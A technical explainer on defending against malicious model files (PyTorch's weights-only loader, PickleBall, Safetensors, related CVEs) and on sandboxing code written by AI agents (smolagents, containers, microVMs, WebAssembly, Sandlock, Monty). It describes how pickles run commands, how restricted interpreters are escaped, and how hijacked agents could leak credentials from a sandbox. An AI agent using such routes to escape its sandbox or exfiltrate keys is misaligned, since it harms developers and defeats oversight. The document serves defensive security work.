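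The loader reimplements pickle's stack machine but supports only some of its instructions. The next table is based on *_weights_only_unpickler.py* from PyTorch 2.6.

| Instruction | Ordinary pickle loading | Weights-only loading |
|---|---|---|
| `GLOBAL` | Imports the named function or class | Looks up the name in the allowlist |
| `REDUCE` | Calls the function on the stack | Calls it only if it is on the allowlist |
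| `BUILD` | Changes the attributes of an object | Does so only for tensors and other listed types |

The loader raises an error if a check fails or if it reaches an instruction it doesn't support. The default list contains the tensor types, the functions that rebuild tensors, and a few ordinary Python types such as `set` and `OrderedDict`. The loader takes the functions directly from this list, so a file can't make it import anything new.

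The square-root pickle from the PickleScan example would fail at its first instruction, because `math.sqrt` isn't on the list. The file is harmless, but the loader only checks whether the function is listed.

The option first appeared in PyTorch 1.13, but loading remained unrestricted by default until release 2.6. Since then, according to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the restriction has been the default unless the program specifies its own pickle module. That default is now well established, as the newest release, from October 2026, is PyTorch 2.15.

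### How users extend the list

Before the change, the developer mikaylagawarecki warned in *BC-Breaking Change* that files containing a whole model as a Python object would not load unless users turned the restriction off. Ordinary state dicts would still load. For files with NumPy arrays or specialised kinds of tensor, users could add the necessary functions to the list of allowed functions.

Suppose that a model file includes a `Vocabulary` object from a library that the user trusts:

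```python
import torch
from text_tools import Vocabulary

with torch.serialization.safe_globals([Vocabulary]):
    model = torch.load("model.pt")
```

The permission applies only inside the indented block. A similar function, `add_safe_globals`, allows the class for the rest of the session. Either way, the user has to judge whether `Vocabulary` is safe with whatever values a stranger's file might give it.

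PyTorch can show which functions in a file are not on the allowed list before loading it, so the user doesn't have to discover them one error at a time. This check can miss types that Python creates during loading, including some of NumPy's number types. In the forum thread *UnpicklingError when loading a trained model*, a user had already added a NumPy function to the allowed list and still couldn't load the file.

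Release 2.6 also has a short denylist of modules that users can't permit: `sys`, `os`, `posix` and `nt`. Python defines `os.system` in `posix` on Linux and in `nt` on Windows. The denylist doesn't cover `eval`, so a user who added `eval` to the allowlist would let any model file run code.

When the loader refuses a file, its error message suggests either setting `weights_only=False`, which "will likely succeed" but can allow arbitrary code execution, or permitting the blocked function. The message recommends these options only for sources or functions the user trusts. But turning the restriction off is much easier than finding out what an unfamiliar function does, so a user in a hurry may remove the protection for files that need checking.

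### What the default list refuses

In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often this problem arises. They were able to download and analyse 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that had models only in pickle format. They compared the functions in each file with PyTorch's default list.

The loader would reject at least one model in 219 repositories (15.4%). People downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in March 2025, the last month of the study. The files used 36 unlisted functions and classes, many from major libraries such as NumPy and Transformers. Adding a few of these to the list could therefore make many of the files loadable, if someone first established that they were safe.

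Some libraries avoid the inconvenience by switching the restriction off. The text-analysis library flair does this because its models need functions that aren't on the default list. A person who follows the instructions for flair's `ner-english-fast`, a model with more than a million downloads, loads it unrestricted without having asked to. Hugging Face's scanner marks some of this model's imports as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues read the file's operations and flair's source code and concluded that the model was harmless, but few users would do that much work.

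Users can override such a library by setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1`, which applies the restriction to every `torch.load` call. However, flair's models then won't load unless the user allows the functions they need.

### How PickleBall writes a list for each library

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to produce these longer lists automatically. It analyses a library's source code to find which functions the library's models need, then allows only those functions when somebody loads a model. The user has to know the model's library and class, but the model's documentation usually names the library.

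Here is a small invented library for labelling the words in a sentence:

```python
class Labels:
    def __init__(self, names: list):
        self.names = names

class Table:
    def __init__(self, filename: str):
        self.filename = filename

    def __reduce__(self):
        return (read_table, (self.filename,))

class Tagger:
    def __init__(self, weights: Table, labels: Labels):
        self.weights = weights
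        self.labels = labels
```

The method `__reduce__` specifies how pickle should rebuild an object. To rebuild a `Table`, pickle calls the library's function `read_table` with a filename.

PickleBall starts with `Tagger`, the class of the finished model. `Tagger` has no `__reduce__` method, so PickleBall adds the class itself to a list of permitted imports. It then queues `Table` and `Labels`, the types of the class's attributes, along with any subclasses of `Tagger`.

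PickleBall next examines `Table`. Because this class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall permits the file to both import and call `read_table`. The function's argument is a string, which pickle can build without calling a function. Finally, PickleBall adds `Labels` to the permitted imports, and the queue is empty.

| Name | Can a model file import it? | Can a model file call it? |
|---|---|---|
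| `Tagger` | Yes | No |
| `Labels` | Yes | No |
| `read_table` | Yes | Yes |
| `os.system` | No | No |

A file that can import `Tagger` but not call it can still create an empty `Tagger` object and fill in its attributes, which is enough for pickle to restore the model.

For real libraries, the lists are much longer. In the study, PickleBall permitted between 767 and 1,816 imports per library, but only 61 to 64 calls. The models used at most 63 imports and 11 calls, so the lists are far from minimal. This may be partly because the researchers included PyTorch's own list for any library that uses parts of PyTorch they couldn't analyse fully.

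### Stand-ins for objects that nobody uses

PickleBall can also leave out something that a model needs. After creating an object, a Python program can give it attributes that aren't in its class definition. For instance, a training program might record which optimiser (the method for adjusting the model's weights) it used. That record is saved in the model's file, although the finished model doesn't need it to label a sentence.

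When PickleBall reaches an unlisted import, it therefore replaces the function or class with an inert stub and continues loading. If the program later calls the stub or tries to read anything from it, PickleBall raises a security error. A harmless model with an unused training record loads normally, while a file that tries to call `os.system` calls the stub instead and triggers the error.

This worked for 12 of the flair models in the study, which contained unlisted types that the models never used. A missing part could change a model's answers without causing an error, so Kellas and colleagues ran the models that had loaded with stubs on larger sets of text, speech and images. The results were the same as with ordinary loading, and no model used a stub.

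PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to produce a library's list, which it needs to do again only when the library changes. Using the list added a median of 1.75% to loading time compared with Python's slower pickle loader. Python normally uses a faster C version, so the slowdown for ordinary users could be larger.

Preparation may be a bigger obstacle, because Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries, changing roughly 10 to 100 lines in each, before their tools could analyse it properly. They suggest that library developers could eventually produce the lists and publish them with each release, which would spare users this work.

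### Four tools on the same 336 models

Kellas and colleagues compared PickleBall with the weights-only loader (using its default list), ModelScan, and ModelTracer, a tool that loads a model and monitors what it does. They used 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones.

| Tool | Malicious models stopped or flagged | Malicious models missed | Harmless models refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
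| ModelScan | 75 | 9 | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | 44 | 40 | 0 |
| Weights-only loader | 84 | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | 84 | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

(One sentence in the study gives ModelScan no false positives, but its results table and another sentence both give 16.)

ModelScan missed nine malicious files, five of which used functions that weren't on its denylist. Three more used functions such as `numpy.load` to fetch more harmful content during loading, which ModelScan couldn't detect by reading the first file. Adding names to the denylist would fix the first five, but adding `numpy.load` would also flag many harmless uses.

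The ninth file contained more than one `STOP` instruction, and ModelScan stopped reading at the first. Python's loader also stops there, so the harmful part wouldn't run unless another malicious program loaded it in an unusual way. Counting this as a miss seems a little harsh.

The researchers had made two of the nine missed files themselves to show that scanners could fail. On the other 82 malicious models, which came from earlier studies of Hugging Face, ModelScan missed seven, or 8.5%. This is close to the 8.4% that Qin and colleagues found with PickleBench.

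ModelTracer missed far more because it looks for only four kinds of request to the operating system, such as starting a program or opening a network connection. It doesn't treat reading or writing files as a warning sign. It also has to run the model to observe it, so it can report an attack only after the attack has begun.

The two restricted loaders stopped all 84 malicious files. These files all relied on functions that a normal model doesn't need, so any sensible allowlist would have stopped them. No one had designed the files to get past an allowlist. The results are therefore good evidence that restricted loading stops the attacks people use now, but weak evidence about attacks designed with these lists in mind.

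### Which harmless models failed to load

The 37.7% refusal rate for the weights-only loader depends heavily on the choice of libraries. It loaded every model from 12 of the libraries and none from the other four:

| Library | Models | Loaded by weights-only loader | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 | 51 | 0 | 15 |
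| The other 12 | 157 | 157 | 155 |

If the researchers had collected fewer YOLOv11 models, the weights-only loader would have refused a much smaller share of the dataset. The survey result of 15.4% is a better guide to how often the loader would refuse a model from a popular pickle-only repository.

PickleBall loaded 46 models that the weights-only loader rejected, but it also rejected two that the weights-only loader accepted. Both were speech models that, while running, loaded a second pickle containing an unlisted function.

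YOLO models account for 44 of PickleBall's 51 refusals. PickleBall refused them because their files used two names for the same class, such as `yolov5.models.common.Conv` and `models.common.Conv`, and only the full name was on the list. If a future version recognised both names and those files had no other problem, it would refuse only seven of the 252 harmless models, or 2.8%.

A refusal is also harder to get past than a false alarm. If ModelScan flags a harmless model, the user can investigate and load it anyway, but if a restricted loader refuses it, the user must extend the list of allowed functions, find another version of the model or give up the protection. A team that mostly uses state dicts will probably see few refusals, but one that relies on YOLO or flair would have to deal with them constantly.

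### Could a file misuse the permitted functions?

An allowlist controls which functions a file can use, but a permitted function may still do harm with the wrong argument. In the example library, a malicious file could make `read_table` open a private document instead of a table of weights. Several permitted functions might also combine to cause harm that none could cause alone. Attackers already exploit other software this way, by combining pieces of code already on the victim's machine.

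Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that PickleBall doesn't prevent this, but say that the attacker has far fewer functions to work with and that they know of no such attack on either restricted loader. That is a good reason to prefer a restricted loader to an unrestricted one. However, the lack of known attacks is only mildly reassuring, because so many models still load without restriction that attackers have little need to find a harder method.

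The objection seems stronger against PickleBall than against PyTorch's default list. People chose the functions on PyTorch's list, and most of them do little except rebuild tensors. PickleBall adds functions because a library uses them, without checking what else they could do.

Writing a restricted loader by hand isn't a safe alternative for most developers. Applegate and Kellas cite a study in which 25% of the projects examined had insecure custom loaders.

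### Flaws in the weights-only loader

The weights-only loader has also had flaws that its list of allowed functions did not protect against. NVD's *CVE-2025-32434 Detail* (2025) describes a way for a model file to run commands even with `weights_only=True`. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and affects PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1.

The cause was an old archive format. In a comment on Hanwate's *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch* (2025), a Fedora bug report, Alexander Lent explains that PyTorch could load this format only without the restriction, and did so even when the user had asked for weights-only loading. Version 2.6.0 added a check that prevents this.

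OSV's advisory *PyTorch* notes that PyTorch's documentation had described weights-only loading as safe. Users who had chosen the option as a precaution were therefore vulnerable too. The release that made weights-only loading the default also fixed this vulnerability.

Another flaw became public in January 2026. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) explains that the loader didn't properly check some instructions or the stated sizes of tensors. A malicious file could therefore corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code. Unlike the attacks in the comparison, this one doesn't require an unlisted function, so a stricter allowlist wouldn't help. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixes the flaw.

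CISA had found no exploitation of this flaw by 30 January 2026, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026). That was only three days after publication, so the finding is weak evidence about later exploitation. Old versions also remain in use. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, packaged in two Debian releases, as vulnerable.

PyTorch's documentation now warns that weights-only loading may still allow memory corruption and doesn't prevent a file from crashing the program or exhausting its resources. PyTorch's *Security Policy*, published with release 2.6, recommends running untrusted models in a sandbox. These flaws are a good reason to keep PyTorch up to date, but not to return to unrestricted loading, which lets a malicious file run code without exploiting any flaw.

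### Safetensors: a format without functions

Safetensors avoids the question of which functions to permit, because its files can't call any. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes the format as a header in JSON followed by the raw numbers. For a tensor with two rows and two columns, the header might contain:

```json
{"layer1.weight": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [2, 2], "data_offsets": [0, 16]}}
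```

The entry gives the tensor's name, number type, shape and data position. The next 16 bytes hold the four numbers. If an attacker replaced `layer1.weight` in the header with `os.system`, a loader would treat it as the name of a tensor.

The program that reads a Safetensors file could still have a bug, like the memory flaw in PyTorch's loader, but the simpler format leaves much less for its developers to get wrong. Trail of Bits (2023) audited the Safetensors library but warns that such reviews have limited time and don't produce a complete list of flaws.

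Safetensors is now the default format for sharing models on Hugging Face, and its developers are working with PyTorch's developers to use it within PyTorch. It can't store arbitrary Python objects, so a library like flair would have to save its vocabulary and settings separately and rebuild the objects with its own code.

A repository with Safetensors weights may still contain pickles. Developers often keep the old file for compatibility when they convert a model. Kellas and colleagues also found adapted versions of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle containing the training settings. These pickles are a risk to a program that opens every file in the folder, but not to someone who loads only the Safetensors file.

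Safetensors doesn't remove the risk from a model's custom Python code either. PyTorch's policy recommends distributing weights and code separately, and checking who wrote the code. A user can then combine weights from a stranger with model code from a library they already trust.

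## smolagents: a restricted interpreter and an isolated machine

Restricted loaders limit what a model file can do while a program loads it. Developers who let AI agents write and run Python need similar limits on that code. smolagents, Hugging Face's library for building agents, can limit it with an interpreter that accepts only part of Python or with one of several isolated environments that run the full language.

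Many agents act by naming a tool and its arguments, and the application then calls the tool. A smolagents agent usually writes a short Python program instead. For example, it can write one loop that searches for three phrases, rather than request each search separately. According to the library's description page, *smolagents 1.25.0* (Roucher, 2026), agents need 30% fewer steps this way.

The program normally runs without anyone reading it first. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution* lists several reasons it could be harmful. The model may make a mistake, or someone may have tampered with it. An agent that browses the web may read a page with hidden instructions, and strangers can send harmful requests to a publicly accessible agent.

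### An interpreter that walks the syntax tree

By default, smolagents runs the agent's code on the developer's own machine, using its own interpreter, LocalPythonExecutor, instead of the ordinary Python one. LocalPythonExecutor parses the code into a syntax tree, as Bandit does, and then executes the operations in the tree itself, one at a time. For the line `total = price * 3`, it looks up `price`, multiplies the value by 3 and stores the result as `total`.

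The interpreter handles every operation in the agent's code, so it can apply rules to each one. Any operation that its developers haven't defined raises an error. The interpreter also blocks imports of modules that aren't on an allowlist. The default list has 11 entries, including `math`, `datetime` and `re`. A developer using smolagents can add others, such as NumPy, but has to authorise submodules like `numpy.random` separately or with a wildcard.

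The interpreter also caps the total number of operations. A `while` loop stops with an error after a million iterations, so an agent that writes an endless loop doesn't block the application forever. Current versions have a time limit as well.

An import list isn't enough, because a permitted module can contain a reference to a forbidden one. Python's `random` module, for instance, uses `os` internally. Hugging Face therefore added a check on every value that an operation returns. The interpreter accepts ordinary types such as numbers, strings and lists, and blocks dangerous functions and modules such as `os.system` and `subprocess`. This check relies partly on a denylist, which may miss some dangerous functions or modules.

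The tutorial warns that a determined attacker or a malicious model could still do harm. For example, if the developer has authorised Pillow, an image library, the agent can save thousands of large images until the disk is full. This doesn't require a flaw, because each save is a permitted operation and a few thousand iterations are far below the iteration cap.

Hugging Face's more recent *Python code executors*, the reference for version 1.26.0, states more bluntly that the local interpreter "is not a security sandbox", and Roucher writes that it "can be bypassed and must not be used as a security boundary". NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail* records a flaw that let code escape the interpreter in version 1.14.0; Hugging Face fixed it in 1.17.0. NVD's *CVE-2026-4963 Detail* records another weakness in a 2026 development version.

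### Why earlier versions of restricted Python failed

Python's developers once tried something similar with `rexec`, a former standard library module that ran untrusted code with a reduced set of modules and built-in functions. For example, it replaced `open` with a version that could read files but not write them.

Python 2.2, released in 2001, changed how classes work and gave restricted code new ways to reach what `rexec` was hiding. Nobody had the time or interest to close all the gaps, so the developers disabled the module in Python 2.3 and later removed it.

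Victor Stinner, one of Python's core developers, made another attempt with pysandbox. It ran untrusted code inside the ordinary interpreter, where Stinner tried to hide every dangerous feature. In November 2013, after three years of work, he abandoned the project and announced that its design was broken.

A restricted interpreter is hard to secure because Python objects carry a lot of information about the program around them. `type(5)` returns the class `int`, and a class holds references to related classes and to its own functions. A function holds a reference to the variables of the module that defined it. Code that starts with a harmless object can follow these references, and some eventually lead to functions that can open files or start programs. The defender has to block every such path, since any one of them is enough for an attack.

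Blocking the paths also makes Python harder to use. pysandbox had to forbid ordinary operations, such as deleting a dictionary entry with `del`, and Stinner concluded that it was impractical for anything much more complicated than arithmetic. Its security also depended on the whole interpreter, which then had more than 126,000 lines of C code in its main folders. A bug in any of them might have let code escape the sandbox. Stinner advised running Python inside an external sandbox instead of trying to build one within the language.

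smolagents avoids some of these problems because its interpreter refuses every operation that it doesn't know, whereas pysandbox started with all of Python and removed parts. But the agent's code still handles ordinary Python objects, and an authorised library runs as ordinary Python. The interpreter therefore has to guard many of the same paths. Hugging Face's warnings seem about right: the local interpreter is useful against a model's mistakes, but a developer shouldn't rely on it against somebody who is trying to get out.

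### What isolated code still shares with the host

The other protections in smolagents let the agent use all of Python but isolate its code from the developer's machine (the host). They differ mainly in how much the code still shares with the host.

The most important shared part is usually the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program sends the kernel a request, known as a system call, to open a file, start another program or use the network. The kernel controls the whole machine, so a program that exploits a flaw in it may gain the same control.

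**A container** has its own files and can't normally see the host's other programs, but it uses the host's kernel, so a kernel bug that affects one container affects them all (*Tracekit Box*, 2026). Sharing a kernel also affects speed. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran a test program beside up to seven others that used memory heavily. In an ordinary container, the test program slowed down as more neighbours started, because they were all waiting for the same parts of the kernel. In a small virtual machine, the neighbours had no such effect.

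**gVisor**, from Google, adds a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program that intercepts the container's system calls and handles them itself as far as it can, so the code has much less direct contact with the host's kernel. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) points out that gVisor still relies on the host's operating system, so it isolates code less strongly than a full virtual machine. gVisor also doesn't support every system call, so some programs won't run.

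**A small virtual machine**, or microVM, has its own complete kernel and runs on simulated hardware. To reach the host, an attacker would have to escape the program that simulates the hardware, according to *SideKernel* (2026). Firecracker, the best known of these programs, simulates few devices, so it has less code to attack. Amazon uses it to run customers' code, and so does E2B, one of the hosted services that smolagents supports.

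**WebAssembly** is a compact instruction format for programs that run inside another program, called a runtime. Developers can compile the whole Python interpreter to this format. With a set of interfaces called WASI, Python code can access only the folders and environment variables the developer supplies. Pydantic's *Comparison to Alternatives* explains that the code can't start other programs or open network connections.

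Pyodide, another WebAssembly version of Python, is less strict because Python code running in it can also run JavaScript in the surrounding runtime. smolagents combined Pyodide with Deno, a JavaScript runtime that restricts access to files and the network. Pydantic, which develops a competing product, rates the security of this combination as "poor".

| Environment | What the code still shares with the host | Used by |
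|---|---|---|
| Container | The kernel | Docker |
| gVisor | The kernel, behind a second one | Modal |
| Small virtual machine | The hardware and the program that runs the virtual machine | E2B |
| WebAssembly | The runtime, and usually the machine's kernel beneath it | Pyodide with Deno |

Hugging Face announced the WebAssembly option in *New in smolagents v1.20.0*, but the reference for version 1.26.0 lists only Blaxel, E2B, Modal and Docker. Developers who want WebAssembly may need to check whether their version still includes it.

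If code escapes from a Docker container on a developer's laptop, it reaches the laptop. A hosted service moves that risk to the provider's machines, but the developer has to send the code and its data to another company. Sandboxes themselves can have flaws, and *ClawLess* (2026) counts 37 published vulnerabilities in Docker over ten years, five with severity scores above 9 out of 10.

### How long a sandbox takes to start

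Stronger isolation usually takes longer to start, although published times vary widely. Pydantic measured how long several environments took to start and calculate `1 + 1`, mostly on a MacBook-class processor in September 2026. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) measured the time to start a complete container on a server.

| Environment | Pydantic | *Goldilocks Isolation* |
|---|---|---|
| WebAssembly with WASI | 0.016 s | Not tested |
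| Docker | 0.195 s | 0.57 s |
| gVisor | Not tested | 0.68 s |
| Kata Containers (small virtual machines) | Not tested | 1.9 s |
| Firecracker (small virtual machines) | Not tested | 2.4 s |
| Daytona, a hosted service | 1.5 s | Not tested |
| Pyodide with Deno | 2.7 s | Not tested |

The WASI time applies only if the developer has already compiled the interpreter to machine code. Otherwise, starting it takes about 0.34 seconds. Both studies come from teams with a product to promote, but the server test results, at least, are unfavourable to that team's own system, Edera, which took 1.1 or 2.5 seconds depending on the mode.

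*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that E2B's Firecracker machines boot in under 200 milliseconds, compared with the 2.4 seconds given for Firecracker here. Both figures can be correct, because booting the virtual machine is only one part of starting a container inside it. A developer comparing services needs to know which steps each figure covers. For example, Daytona advertises sandbox creation in under 90 milliseconds, but Pydantic's 1.5 seconds included creating the sandbox and running the first command from another city.

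Even the order can change between studies. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) lists about 100 milliseconds for Firecracker, 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker, the reverse of the order in the server tests. However, Wang and Zheng measured only Docker themselves. The server tests are better evidence for the order because all three ran on the same machine.

These delays matter little if an agent starts one sandbox and keeps it for the whole task. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that its agents waited 0.5 to 3 seconds for each reply from a language model, so a single Docker start would hardly be noticeable. But if an agent starts a new container for each of 30 short commands, the times in the table total 6 to 17 seconds.

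Installing and loading packages also takes time. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) prepared a set of small snapshots, each with some of the packages and data that agents' programs commonly need. Starting from a suitable snapshot reduced start-up time by a factor of 3 to 22 compared with existing methods that used the same storage. Total run time fell by a smaller factor, 1.3 to 3.3, because the programs still had to do their work.

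Isolation also adds overhead while the code runs, and the amount depends on the task. In *Caging the Agents*, gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to reply. In the server tests, a simple web-server benchmark took 220 milliseconds with gVisor and 15 with Docker, because serving many small requests requires many system calls. Memory is rarely a limiting factor for plain containers. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) measured about 50 MB for an idle sandbox and 200 MB at peak.

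### The example script under both protections

The script from the Bandit section shows how the two protections differ. In this example, an agent wrote the script, and the developer has supplied an `input` function that passes on strangers' answers. The isolated environment is a fresh Docker container with no network connection, passwords or access to the host's folders. It contains pandas and copies of `helpers.py` and `results.pkl`.

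With its default settings, the local interpreter stops at line 1 because `ast` isn't on the list of allowed imports, even though the script needs it only for the harmless `ast.literal_eval`. The next table shows what would happen if each line ran separately.

| Line | Local interpreter, default imports | Docker container |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6, imports | Refuses all six | Imports everything |
| 8, `eval` on a constant | Refuses | Returns 5 |
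| 9, `ast.literal_eval` | Refuses, because `ast` is missing | Reads the list |
| 10, name of a folder | Stores the text | Stores the text |
| 11, `os.system` on a joined string | Refuses | Lists a folder, and runs any command the stranger added |
| 12, subprocess with a fixed list | Refuses | Prints the date |
| 13, `pd.read_pickle` | Refuses | Loads the file, and runs any command in it |
| 14, helper from another file | Refuses | Runs the stranger's expression |
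| 15 and 16, `eval` through a variable | Refuses | Runs the stranger's expression |
| 17, deletion of a folder | Refuses | Deletes a folder in the container |

The interpreter stops all four lines that are dangerous whatever the pickle file contains (11, 14, 16 and 17), whereas Bandit flagged only line 11. Giving `eval` another name on line 15 doesn't get around this, because the interpreter doesn't supply `eval`. Deleting a folder fails because `shutil` isn't on the interpreter's list of allowed imports, whereas Bandit would need a rule for `shutil.rmtree`.

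The restricted interpreter also refuses several harmless lines. This is less of a nuisance for an agent than for a person, since smolagents returns the error to the model, which can try again. A model can easily replace `eval("2 + 3")` with `2 + 3`, but replacing pandas is harder.

Suppose the developer therefore authorises `pandas` and `helpers`. The local interpreter applies its rules only to the code the agent wrote. When that code calls a library function, ordinary Python runs the function with the application's full privileges. Line 13 then loads the pickle on the developer's machine and runs any command in it. On line 14, `calculate` passes the stranger's text to the real `eval`. The check on returned values comes too late, because the harm happens while the function is running.

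Once a developer trusts a file or a library, the interpreter therefore has the same gaps as Bandit on these two lines. For this reason, the security company NCC Group advises against extending the import list. It recommends that developers limit the agent's code to things like logic, arithmetic and calling tools, and write specific, constrained tools for anything that involves a database or the internet.

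The container is no better at recognising danger. It runs every line, including the stranger's commands, without warning. On line 17, a stranger can delete the copy of `results.pkl` or Python itself, but the original files are outside the container, and the developer can discard the damaged container and start a new one. The main advantage of isolation over scanning is that protection depends on what the code can reach rather than how it is written, so nobody has to anticipate the harmful function in a pattern list.

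### What the developer puts into the sandbox

The container in this example was safe partly because it held nothing valuable, but a useful coding agent normally needs access to real files. If the developer gives the container write access to the real project folder, the stranger can use line 17 to delete the project. The container would still be working as designed, because the developer permitted changes to that folder.

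Credentials raise the same problem. If the container has an access key in an environment variable and a network connection, an expression typed on line 14 or 16 could read the key and send it elsewhere. Cohen and Fogel (2026) compared 14 sandboxes for coding agents in *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?* and concluded that isolation protects the host from the sandbox but doesn't protect what is inside the sandbox. They work for a security company, but their conclusion follows from how sandboxes work.

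Hugging Face's own tutorial shows how to set up a Docker container with a limit of 512 MB of memory, at most 100 processes and a user account with few rights. The same set-up passes the developer's Hugging Face access token into the container and leaves Docker's default network connection on. The limits protect the host fairly well, but code in the container could still copy the token.

The token is there because the example runs the whole agent inside the container, and the agent needs it to contact a language model. smolagents also has a simpler arrangement in which the agent stays on the developer's machine and sends only its Python snippets to the sandbox, so the sandbox needs no access key. The tutorial recommends this arrangement for most applications, although agents that manage other agents can't use it. Modal describes running the agent inside the sandbox as easier to start with,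 and running it outside as a better separation of responsibilities.

Because the agent stays outside the sandbox, data has to cross between the sandbox and the host. If that data were pickled, hostile code could bypass the sandbox by sending a pickle that ran a command on the host. smolagents therefore uses JSON by default. Its `allow_pickle` option handles objects that JSON can't represent, but according to the reference, developers should use it only if they fully trust the sandbox.

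Some agents need both private files and a network connection. Anthropic's sandbox for local agents filters the network by domain, so a program can contact only approved websites. Wang and Zheng argue that approving a whole domain may allow too much, since an attacker could use a legitimate service to receive stolen data. Their tool, Sandlock, can also restrict what kinds of request a program makes and which parts of a website it can reach.

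Sandlock can also divide a task into stages with different permissions. One stage might read a private spreadsheet without a network connection and pass on only the monthly totals. The next stage could send those totals to a website but couldn't open the spreadsheet. Even if hidden instructions took over the second stage, it couldn't read the rest of the data. The first stage could still pass on too much, so the developer has to divide the task carefully.

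An application can use Sandlock to observe the commands that a program starts and look for names such as `curl`, a tool for transferring data. Wang and Zheng warn against relying on these names because an attacker "can rename or reimplement the tool". They suggest using a match only as a signal to tighten restrictions that the kernel enforces. Sandlock behaved correctly in all ten of their tests, an encouraging result from a very small sample. Sandlock shares the host's kernel, and they recommend a small virtual machine for running hostile code from many users.

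Files that leave the sandbox also need checking. If an agent writes a web application that calls `eval` on visitors' text, running its tests in a container does no harm, but the flaw is still there when the developer copies the application to a server. Sandlock can hold file changes until somebody accepts or discards them, but a reviewer still has to notice the `eval`.

### Monty: code that receives only chosen functions

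A sandbox usually starts as a complete computer from which the developer removes access. Pydantic, which makes tools for Python developers, argues that this is backwards, since any access the developer forgets to remove stays available. Its interpreter, Monty, starts with almost no access to the outside world and lets the developer add individual functions. This is a fairly pure form of capability restriction, the same principle that PyTorch's weights-only loader applies to model files.

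The following program, adapted from an example in Pydantic's *Security Model*, gives the agent's code one function:

```python
from pydantic_monty import Monty

def get_price(item):
    return {"pen": 3, "book": 12}[item]

with Monty() as pool:
    with pool.checkout() as session:
        total = session.feed_run(
            "get_price('book') * 2",
            external_lookup={"get_price": get_price},
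        )
```

The string `"get_price('book') * 2"` stands for code that a model wrote. Monty pauses when it reaches the call to `get_price`. Ordinary Python runs the function outside Monty and returns 12, and Monty then resumes and calculates 24. The code can call `get_price` any number of times, within any limits the developer sets, but it can't open a file, read an environment variable, connect to a website or start a program.

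Monty is an interpreter written from scratch in Rust. `rexec` and pysandbox tried to hide dangerous operations that the interpreter could perform, whereas Monty has no built-in instruction for reading a file on the host. If code tries to read one, Monty pauses and passes the request to a separate component, which blocks it unless the developer has granted access to the file's folder.

Monty does support `eval` and `exec`. The code they run has the same limits and the same access as the code that called them, so a stranger's text on line 16 of the example script could do only what the script could do. Bandit would still flag a direct call to `eval` in such code, but the warning would be much less important. It would matter somewhat, because the stranger's text could call any function the developer had supplied, such as `send_email`.

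The risk from the helper function on line 14 depends on how the developer grants access to it. If the developer gives Monty read access to the folder that contains `helpers.py`, Monty runs the file itself, and the `eval` inside `calculate` stays within the sandbox. If the developer instead supplies `calculate` as an outside function, ordinary Python runs it with the application's full privileges, and the stranger's text reaches the real `eval`, as it did when the developer authorised `helpers` in smolagents.

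Pydantic acknowledges that Monty can't make an unsafe function safe. For example, a function that reads the file at any path it's given would let the agent's code read every file the application can. `get_price` is safer because it can only look up prices. Likewise, a developer could let an agent answer questions about one customer's orders by supplying a function that returns only those orders, instead of one that runs any database query.

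Monty also supports much less of Python than a container does. It includes only part of the standard library, and code inside it can't import packages such as pandas. The developer would therefore have to supply a function for line 13 of the script that loads the table outside Monty and deals with the risks of pickle. An agent that calculates prices or combines search results can probably work within these restrictions, but one that installs packages and runs a project's tests needs something closer to a complete computer.

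Monty's other attraction is speed. In Pydantic's test, starting a new Monty session and running `1 + 1` took 0.8 milliseconds, compared with 195 for Docker. The comparison slightly favours Monty because its worker process was already running, while Docker started from nothing. Starting the worker as well raised Monty's time to about 5 milliseconds.

Monty's limits on memory and running time are off by default, so developers have to set them. Without them, a program could run for hours or use most of the machine's memory. In a brief outside check in May 2026, the developer Simon Willison asked Claude Code to examine the latest release and reported that the limits on time, memory and recursion all appeared to work (Willison, 2026).

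Monty is also new, and Pydantic's *Hack Monty* reports a vulnerability revealed by a security disclosure. Code that escapes from the free version reaches a process on the application's machine, with the application's privileges. Pydantic's commercial version runs Monty in a separate container, so an attacker would have to escape both. Users of the free version can do something similar by running the application and Monty together in a container that holds only the files and keys the application needs.
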